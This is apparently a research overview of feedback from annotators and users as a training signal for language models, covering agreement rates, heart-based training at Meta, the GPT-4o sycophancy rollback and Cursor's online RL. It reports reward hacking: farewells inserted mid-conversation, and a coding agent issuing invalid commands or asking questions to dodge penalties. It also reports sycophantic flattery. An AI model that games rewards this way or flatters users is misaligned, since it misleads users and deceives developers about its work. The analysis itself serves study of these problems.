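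In an early OpenAI project on summarising text, the labellers' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers' own. For *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept in close contact with their labellers, trained them and paid them by the hour. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. With suitable training, people who had no stake in the model could therefore apply the developer's standard about as well as the developer's own staff.

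For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, how often applicants ranked answers the way the researchers did. Because the researchers selected these contractors partly for agreeing with them, that agreement is weak evidence that the contractors were good judges in general. The researchers also hired a second group who had not taken the test, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened contractors did, so screening wasn't needed to get consistent labels.

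Bai, Jones and colleagues took a looser approach for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, letting crowdworkers hold their own conversations with the model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Less training may explain this, but the researchers were also judging replies to questions that the crowdworkers had asked.

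| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers with one another, 2020 | 73% |
| OpenAI's labellers with its researchers, 2020 | 77% |
| InstructGPT's screened labellers with one another, 2022 | 73% |
| InstructGPT's unscreened labellers with one another, 2022 | 77% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers, 2022 | 63% |
| Internal with external annotators in Yan and colleagues' test, 2024 | 70% |

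The projects differed in their answers, instructions and treatment of ties, so small gaps between these rates mean little. If the judges had to pick one of two answers and chose each about half the time, 63% agreement would be a kappa of only 0.26, and 77% would be 0.54.

### What outsiders cannot know

The judges in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 comparisons evaluated answers to other people's questions, so their agreement doesn't show how well they understood the people who asked.

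*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' and outsiders' labels for the emotions in social media posts. In the study, 123 people submitted a total of 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six outsiders then labelled each post. For individual emotions, agreement (kappa) between the outsiders' majority label and the writer's own ranged from 0 to 0.45.

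Three of the six outsiders shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and they did slightly better than the other three. On average across the emotions, 38% of their labels matched the writer's, and they found 29% of the emotions the writer had marked. AI models were right just as often when they named an emotion, but they found 50% of the emotions the writer had marked, mostly because they named more.

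Writers and outsiders came from the same recruitment site and earned similar amounts, and neither group had a stake in a model. The gap between them is therefore good evidence that knowledge matters, separately from pay and stake. Some of the gap may come from errors by the writers, who were labelling posts up to a year old and may have forgotten how they felt.

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) ran an equivalent test for chatbots in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. Crowdworkers talked to GPT-4o or a Llama model for about ten turns each, then rated how much they liked the conversation. They described an emotional experience of their own in one setting and asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, in the other. Three outsiders then read a selection of the conversations and rated them as if they had been the user. Both groups earned about $15 an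 hour.

The outsiders' average rating correlated with the user's own rating at 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the assigned topics, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the conversation the lowest possible score of 1, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

Outsiders did better on assigned topics, as expected if the problem is that they don't know the user's situation. But there were only about 50 conversations of each kind, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.58 for assigned topics and from −0.14 to 0.40 for the others. The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how closely their average could correlate with any other measure. Even so, if their agreement was at the top of the reported range, an average of three raters could have reached a correlation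 of about 0.7 with a perfectly reliable measure of what users liked.

Outsiders missed, among other things, whether the chatbot talked like the user. Users who felt that it did liked the conversation much more, but outsiders' ratings of this similarity were not positively related to the users' own. In one conversation about taxes, the chatbot's replies were full of "Ah" and "huh", and the user began formally but gradually loosened up. The outsiders thought the two styles matched well, but the user disagreed, perhaps because they were the one who had to adjust.

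Averaging ratings from more outsiders makes them more consistent, but doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the user's own judgement. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to rate 200 conversations about films from the viewpoint of the person looking for a recommendation. For satisfaction, a single rating had a reliability of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging about five raised it to 0.69. For rapport, reliability rose from 0.15 to 0.47. These figures don't show whether the person looking for a film was satisfied. Raters also tended to form one overall impression and repeat it under different headings.

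Expertise also raises consistency. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. The experts agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers agreed with them, and the AI models came close to the experts. The judges agreed most on things they could see in the text, such as whether a reply contained practical advice. The experts also agreed fairly well on how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, though only that person could say whether they were right.

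This limits research on personalised chatbots, which try to suit an individual user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had models tailor answers to real users, using facts about them from their past conversations. Three annotators who had never met these users judged 54.6% of the tailored answers to be no better than generic ones. The researchers acknowledge that ideally the users themselves would judge the answers.

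### Choices people made for themselves

Pick-a-Pic, a dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues released in 2023, contains people's judgements of images they had requested. Visitors to a free website typed a description, received two generated images and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. The site collected more than half a million of these judgements. The visitors had a stake in getting a good picture, but hardly any in the model that researchers would later train on their choices.

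The researchers also asked other people to predict the visitors' choices. These outsiders were right 68.0% of the time, and a model trained on the dataset was right 70.5% of the time. The outsiders could predict many of the choices, presumably because many people dislike the same flaws, such as distorted hands. The visitors themselves would have had almost no preference in some of the 32% of choices that the outsiders got wrong, so the share that outsiders missed for lack of knowledge must be smaller.

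### When people misjudge their own benefit

All these studies treat the person concerned as the authority on what is good for them. That is reasonable for an image or a necklace, but less so for advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Participants had a real stake in the advice and knew far more about the conflict than any annotator could, yet their ratings favoured the version that probably served them worse. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in conversations about politics, where people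 enjoyed flattering chatbots more and tended to see them as unbiased.

People can also be wrong about something as concrete as time. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

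Before the results came out, outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted time savings of nearly 40%, which was further from the truth than the programmers' estimates. This kind of error had to be corrected by timing the work, since choosing different judges would not have helped.

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial later that year, and in February 2026 it reported that returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The gap in the first trial between what programmers believed and what was measured still matters for feedback, because a thumbs-up for a coding session reflects the programmer's belief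 that it helped.

### Paid raters and flattery

Paid annotators also seem to reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Other things being equal, the crowdworkers were up to about 6% more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the views of the person asking, and such agreement was one of the best predictors of their choices.

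Those crowdworkers were judging replies to their own messages, however, so they were the people being flattered. Their behaviour shows that paid annotators can still be swayed by flattery, but not how a paid outsider would judge the same replies.

A second test in the paper comes closer to that. Crowdworkers compared two answers to people who had stated a common misconception, one that corrected it and one that agreed with it convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Here the likely cause is ignorance, because the raters had no beliefs to defend and some of them couldn't tell which answer was true.

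To separate the two causes, the person who asked and a paid outsider would have to judge the same flattering and honest answers. This would also help answer Schulman's question about whether the prompt's author should be the judge. Outsiders would probably be less swayed by flattery about someone else's quarrel, but they would need to know the facts to notice a confident mistake. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

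### Testing stake on its own

No published experiment seems to have randomly given some judges a stake in a language model while keeping everyone's pay and skill the same. The music-player experiment didn't measure accuracy, and the dragon-training competition changed more than the bonus.

A suitable experiment could recruit shop owners who want help replying to customer complaints. All of them would earn the same hourly wage, follow the same instructions and receive a year's free use of a model. The researchers would train the model on the owner's own labels for a random half, and on another participant's labels for the rest. The models would be worth about the same to both groups, but only owners in the first group could improve theirs by labelling carefully. Each model would learn from only one person, because pooling labels would give each owner less reason to take care.

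Each owner could judge 100 pairs of replies, half to complaints from their own shop and half to complaints from another participant's. Half of the pairs would include a reply with a planted error, such as a promise that breaks the shop's refund policy. Everyone would have the policy in front of them. The researchers would repeat some pairs to check consistency and include some replies that flattered the owner at the customer's expense.

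The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose a stake raised the share of planted errors that people caught from 80% to 83%. If every judgement were independent, detecting this difference reliably would take about 2,600 judgements in each group. But someone who is careful with one pair is usually careful with the next, so 50 judgements from one person provide less information than 50 from different people. If each person made 50 judgements, with a modest correlation of 0.05 between one person's judgements, each group would need about 180 people.

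If a stake works by making people try harder, owners who have one should catch more errors in replies to both shops. Knowing what a customer wants should help owners only with replies to their own shop, whether or not they have a stake. If owners with a stake caught more errors but also chose more of the flattering replies, the experiment would show both a benefit and a drawback of asking the people concerned.

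## User feedback as a training signal in deployed products

Companies already train models on feedback from the users who asked the questions. This feedback is plentiful, but companies can't check it the way they check annotators' work.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, to attract heart reactions. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand.

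Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. If a new user's share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. People who already like a chatbot presumably give more hearts and also return more often, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users return.

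The researchers first trained a reward model to predict hearts. They collected a million examples, each with a message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and labelled the message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of hearted messages to 10% because, at the natural rate, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. Given one hearted and one unhearted message from later conversations, the model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time.

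The zeros in this dataset are hard to interpret, since leaving no heart doesn't mean someone disliked the answer. The hearted and unhearted messages also come from different conversations, so the reward model may partly learn which topics attract hearts instead of which answers deserve them. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, threw away one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. This result is reassuring about the format, but the labels came from crowdworkers whose job was to judge every pair, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a missing heart.

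Next, the researchers checked whether the scores predicted what users would do. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. They compared these averages with the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users. The correlation between the averages and the actual changes in how often users gave hearts was 0.95, so Meta could predict fairly well before a release whether a new version would attract more hearts.

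None of those ten versions had been trained directly to attract hearts, and a score can become less informative once models are trained to raise it. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that training a live recommendation system against a reward model brought no clear gain on most measures of engagement. A second training method brought small gains, but the two tests ran at different times.

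In the last step, Meta trained the chatbot on scores for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, and the safety score from one trained on expert annotators' labels. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one. Meta kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts.

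| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate among live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Because hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million messages. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, since the calculation treats all messages as independent when some people send many.

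### What attracted the hearts

The chatbot became somewhat less helpful and less safe, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that it maintained both qualities. They report that the aggressive version lost 16% of its helpfulness, but this percentage is hard to interpret because only the gaps between reward scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version.

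Since the helpfulness score predicts annotators' choices, the drop also shows that annotators and the users who leave hearts want somewhat different things, though not which group is right. The answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, and the gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

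The aggressive version also said goodbye too often. A satisfied user often thanks the chatbot, gets a friendly farewell and puts a heart on it. The heart may be for the whole conversation, but the reward model credits the last message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so training made farewells more common, even in conversations that weren't over. When one person typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

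This is reward hacking, in which training raises a score without producing what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues limited it by keeping the weight on hearts low. They suggest a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

Some feedback conflicted with the developer's aims. People rarely give a heart to an answer that refuses their request, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Someone who wants dangerous instructions has a stake in getting them and can judge whether they did. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier made little difference, so Han and colleagues left them in and relied on the separate safety score to counteract them.

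### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before Meta's paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on user feedback. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

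The update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". Together, they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

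Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. A change that favours the flattering answer by 0.15 points would leave the honest one ahead by 0.05, and so would a second change of the same size alone. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. OpenAI's posts give no results for the update without the thumbs signal, so we cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

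Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and launched the update because the users who had tried it were positive.

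The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on thumbs produces a more flattering model, and that model then scores better on a test that counts thumbs. The expert testers had a different standard because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. A few members of staff noticed something that didn't show up in users' ratings, though OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how often such testers raise false alarms.

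OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It did not stop training on user feedback. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not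 explain in either post how to measure long-term satisfaction.

### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down shows that someone disliked an answer, while a written reply can show what they wanted instead. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such replies in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, by having GPT-4o sort users' messages into types. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request and 5% repeated a request without adding anything. Another 26.5% retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise.

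Written feedback is far more common than heart reactions on Meta AI, and most of it asks for something different. But the category is broad and includes messages from people who were only clarifying their first one.

Jin and colleagues describe two versions of an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. The first uses a user's follow-up messages. For example, if a user asks for advice and then replies that they would like some statistics, the model rewrites its original answer to address the reply, and the developer stores the rewrite as preferred to the original. This preference is inferred from the reply, since the user never compared the two answers. The second version needs no reply. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and the worst, taking into account a summary of what the user seemed to like in earlier conversations.

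Each version has a baseline. In the first version's baseline, the model tries again without access to its earlier answer or the user's reply. In the second's, the reward model does not use the user's history. The next table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, judging with access to each user's history, preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The table also gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that is not tailored to individual users.

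| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers without the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model that ignores the user | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model that uses the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on new answers alone, without any information from users, raised the first score by 13.8 points, and using users' replies added another 5.7. On the standard test, the replies added only half a point. This is what one would expect if users' main advantage is knowing what they themselves want.

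The judge in the first column was an AI model estimating what each user would have thought. Ten people who checked a sample of answers also preferred the trained models to the original Llama, in 73% and 74% of cases, but they weren't the users who had asked the questions. To avoid training on the output of an OpenAI model, Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so some of the users' complaints were applied to answers those users had never seen.

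The approach also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. In this experiment, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. The researchers used existing human labels to locate the mistakes, so the result shows the value of accurate complaints, not how often real users would make them.

Filtering made the largest difference. Jin and colleagues' model gained 23.4 points on the user-based test when they filtered the rewrites for quality, but only 2.5 points when they didn't. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Users sometimes contradict their earlier requests or ask for something harmful, so a model that follows every reply can easily make an answer worse.

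Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. They compare how probable each word of an answer was before and after the model sees the user's next message. In their example, someone asks for only a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds an explanation. When the user complains, the extra words become less probable. The training signal for each word is

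log (probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. If the probability stays the same, the signal is zero, so an unrelated reply should have little effect.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and improved slightly on the other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The method depends on the model's own reaction to the user, so if a model tends to give in when someone insists that a correct answer is wrong, training would presumably make it give in sooner.

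### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers give feedback on suggested code by choosing whether to use it. In the code editor Cursor, a model called Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains the model on these decisions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

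Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it, though the real formula also accounts for the suggestion's size. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 25 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, getting about as many useful suggestions with 21 fewer interruptions.

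*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's agent for carrying out whole coding tasks. It reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for serious faults. Cursor releases versions this often because feedback on an old version is a poor guide to improving the current one. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

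Composer's training produced reward hacking too. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, so an agent that was likely to fail could avoid a penalty by issuing one. Training encouraged this until Cursor started counting invalid commands as failures. The reward also depended on the edits the agent made, so the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Composer began to edit less, and Cursor changed the reward formula again.

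Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than in simulated tests, because people who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. That is plausible for code, where a missing edit is obvious. It was less true of Meta's chatbot, where unnecessary farewells were most common in the version that received the most heart reactions.

*Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some users of the coding assistant wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted it to do more. An average acceptance rate would hide this difference, so Copilot now lets each user choose how readily it makes suggestions.

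As agents take on longer tasks, users will judge them less often, though they will be judging a finished result. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to learn more from each judgement. The agent repeats a task in a saved copy of the user's files, then grades the new attempts using the one piece of feedback it received. This improved its later work, but the feedback came from a simulated user with a detailed marking scheme and was probably clearer than what most people would write.

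### Estimating which users pay attention

A programmer who accepts bad code will have to fix it, but someone choosing between two chatbot answers can click on either and carry on. Cai and Li propose a way to identify careless users by showing them one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A user's chance of choosing the stronger model's answer is

0.5 + η(μ − 0.5)

where η is the user's attentiveness and μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model in about 45 of 50 comparisons, while someone with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it in about 29. A user who chooses it 37 times has an estimated attentiveness of (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.6. The method also estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, which stops it from reading too much into one person's lucky or unlucky run. The developer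 then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the choice when a simulated user was attentive, and otherwise the choice was random. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their labels. The last three columns show how often the trained model beat the untrained one.

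| Models compared | Stronger model wins | All users | Filtered users | Filter using true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was better than the other. When both answers came from the same model, careful users had no reason to favour either side, so their choices looked just like guesses.

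The simulation leaves out a serious problem because all its careful users have the same taste. For the main analysis, Cai and Li assume every careful user would prefer the stronger model equally often. But someone who likes short, blunt answers might sincerely prefer the weaker model half the time, and the filter would treat them as someone clicking at random. It could also discard the labels of a Welsh speaker who prefers the generally weaker model because its Welsh is better.

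Someone who prefers the weaker model more often than the stronger one is easier to distinguish from a guesser. A guesser would choose the stronger model 15 or fewer times out of 50 only about 0.3% of the time. But a hostile user who deliberately picks worse answers could produce the same record. The filter would also miss someone who votes honestly on most questions and lies about a few.

Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. This should help when preferences depend on the subject, as they do for the Welsh speaker, but less when two people want different answers to the same question. A developer could also occasionally include an answer with a fault nobody would want, such as stopping mid-sentence. Choosing that answer would be better evidence of carelessness than preferring a weaker model, though users might resent being tested.

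### Who responds

Filtering can only select feedback from the people who give it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) reports on a study with eBay that examined existing feedback tools. Common problems were that people couldn't easily find the tools, didn't understand their terms and got little in return for using them. People who respond anyway may be unusually pleased, annoyed or fond of the product.

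People who give feedback may also use a chatbot for different purposes than people who don't. On Meta AI, hearts were concentrated in conversations about emotional bonds, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose companionship makes up 10% of a chatbot's million messages and gets a heart 0.5% of the time, while everything else gets one 0.056% of the time. The overall rate would be about one in a thousand, but a tenth of the messages would supply half of the hearts. A developer who trained on those hearts would give companionship influence far out of proportion to its share of use.

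Heavy users can distort the data in a similar way. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than training on about the same amount of data from only 10. A company could therefore benefit from limiting how much feedback it takes from any one person.

Users' behaviour can provide feedback even when they never rate anything, but it can be hard to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out that a polite user may thank an assistant that didn't help and then give up, whereas in a shop the missing purchase would reveal the failure. It recommends ignoring unclear reactions and trusting users' verdicts only when they can check the result. For example, a programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone asking about a drug interaction usually can't check the answer.

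### Satisfaction now and benefit later

Some consequences appear only after the user has given a rating. *Learning through Discernment* suggests learning from returned purchases and cancelled bookings, and Cursor already tracks whether edits stay in the code. Because these signals are collected later, people have more time to notice mistakes, but an edit that stays in the code may still contain a bug that nobody has found.

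Companies can also measure sales or return visits. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and learns from clicks every day. In a thirty-day test, the new system increased orders by 10.3% and the share of people who returned within seven days by 3.7%. In a separate ten-day test, the daily updates increased clicks. But an order doesn't show that the customer was glad to have bought the product, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual answers.

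*Who's in Charge?* (2026) shows how much a user's first reaction can differ from their later one. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In some, people asked for help with messages to partners or relatives, accepted the drafts with replies such as "perfect" and sent them unchanged. The study also found people who regretted sending such messages, and some said "I regretted it instantly". Only 0.018% of conversations showed signs that people had acted against their own values in this way, but someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

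Asking users for feedback later wouldn't always help. The researchers also found people who came to believe conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories and expressed no regret, so they would probably have rated the chatbot highly even then.

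## How labelling errors change the trained model

A user who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice and an annotator who clicks at random both put wrong labels into the training data. Random clicks mostly weaken what the model learns, and a developer can make up for much of the loss by collecting more labels. But if many users make the same mistake, the model learns it no matter how many labels the developer collects.

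### Random errors

In the models of Liu and colleagues and Cai and Li, the attentiveness formula also applies to a single pair of answers. If a careful judge has a probability p of choosing answer A, someone with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

With p = 0.7 and η = 0.5, the probability of choosing A is 0.6. A still ranks above the other answer, as it would at any attentiveness above zero, but the gap between their scores under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41. The developer also needs about four times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better, because 96 votes out of 160 are about as convincing as 28 out of 40.

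Careless labelling shrinks strong preferences more than mild ones. If annotators judge carefully half the time and guess at random otherwise (an attentiveness of 0.5), no answer can win more than 75% of the choices on average. If careful judges prefer answer A 95% of the time, the gap between the two answers, measured in log-odds, falls from 2.94 to 0.97. Careless labels can therefore make a terrible answer look only somewhat worse than a good one.

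Reversing a share ε of a careful person's labels has the same effect as mixing in enough coin flips to lower attentiveness to 1 − 2ε. An attentiveness of 0.5 therefore corresponds to reversing 25% of labels. This conversion makes it easier to interpret experiments in which researchers add errors by reversing labels.

Labelling errors are sure to preserve a reward model's ranking of answers only if annotators are equally careless about every quality they judge. Suppose a reward model trained on careful annotators' choices would give 0.85 points for accuracy and 0.6 for a warm tone, so that an accurate answer without a warm tone scores 0.25 higher than a warm but inaccurate one. If annotators always notice the tone but check the facts only half the time, the model gives about 0.41 points for accuracy, and the warm but inaccurate answer scores 0.19 higher.

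### Errors that many people share

A habit shared by 30% of raters can reverse the result, as in the earlier example of annotators who secretly used a chatbot. If careful judges prefer a short, correct answer to a longer, faulty one 60% of the time, but those 30% of raters always pick the longer one, the correct answer wins only 42% of the choices. Collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the correct answer's chance of winning a majority by luck falls from about one in five with 10 labels to about one in 25 with 100 and almost zero with 1,000.

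Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a general formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If an influence changes the probability of a choice by δ in a fraction f of the labels, the average probability shifts by f × δ, regardless of the number of labels. In the example, the shift is 0.3 × −0.6, or −18 percentage points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators under prolonged strain, for example from reading disturbing material, may come to prefer comforting answers, but they have no measurements of this effect in preference data.

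Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the model. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by

exp(score gap / strength of the penalty)

If a bias moves an even split to 53%, the score gap is about 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the favoured type of answer rise by a factor of 3.3, so if the model originally gave it 20% of the time, it would appear 45% of the time. A developer could partly make up for careless labels by weakening the penalty, which restores the influence of the smaller score gaps but would also amplify any shared bias.

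Errors can also be shared within a team without pointing the same way overall. One supplier's annotators might have learned to favour long answers and another's short ones. The average may then be about right, but the developer has fewer independent opinions than it appears to have. For N annotators in teams of n, where the correlation between teammates is ρ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

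With a correlation of 0.1 within each team, 1,000 annotators in teams of 200 provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures as an illustration, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

#### Flattery as a shared bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that if raters on balance prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake, a reward model can learn to favour agreement even with unlimited data.

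To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic answers, researchers added a wrong belief to factual questions, such as a user suggesting an incorrect answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so optimising for a reward model can also make answers more honest if the scores favour correction.

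Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that labels from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent judges. A prompt writer who believes something false may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent judge is less likely to share the belief.

#### Comparing careless and biased labels

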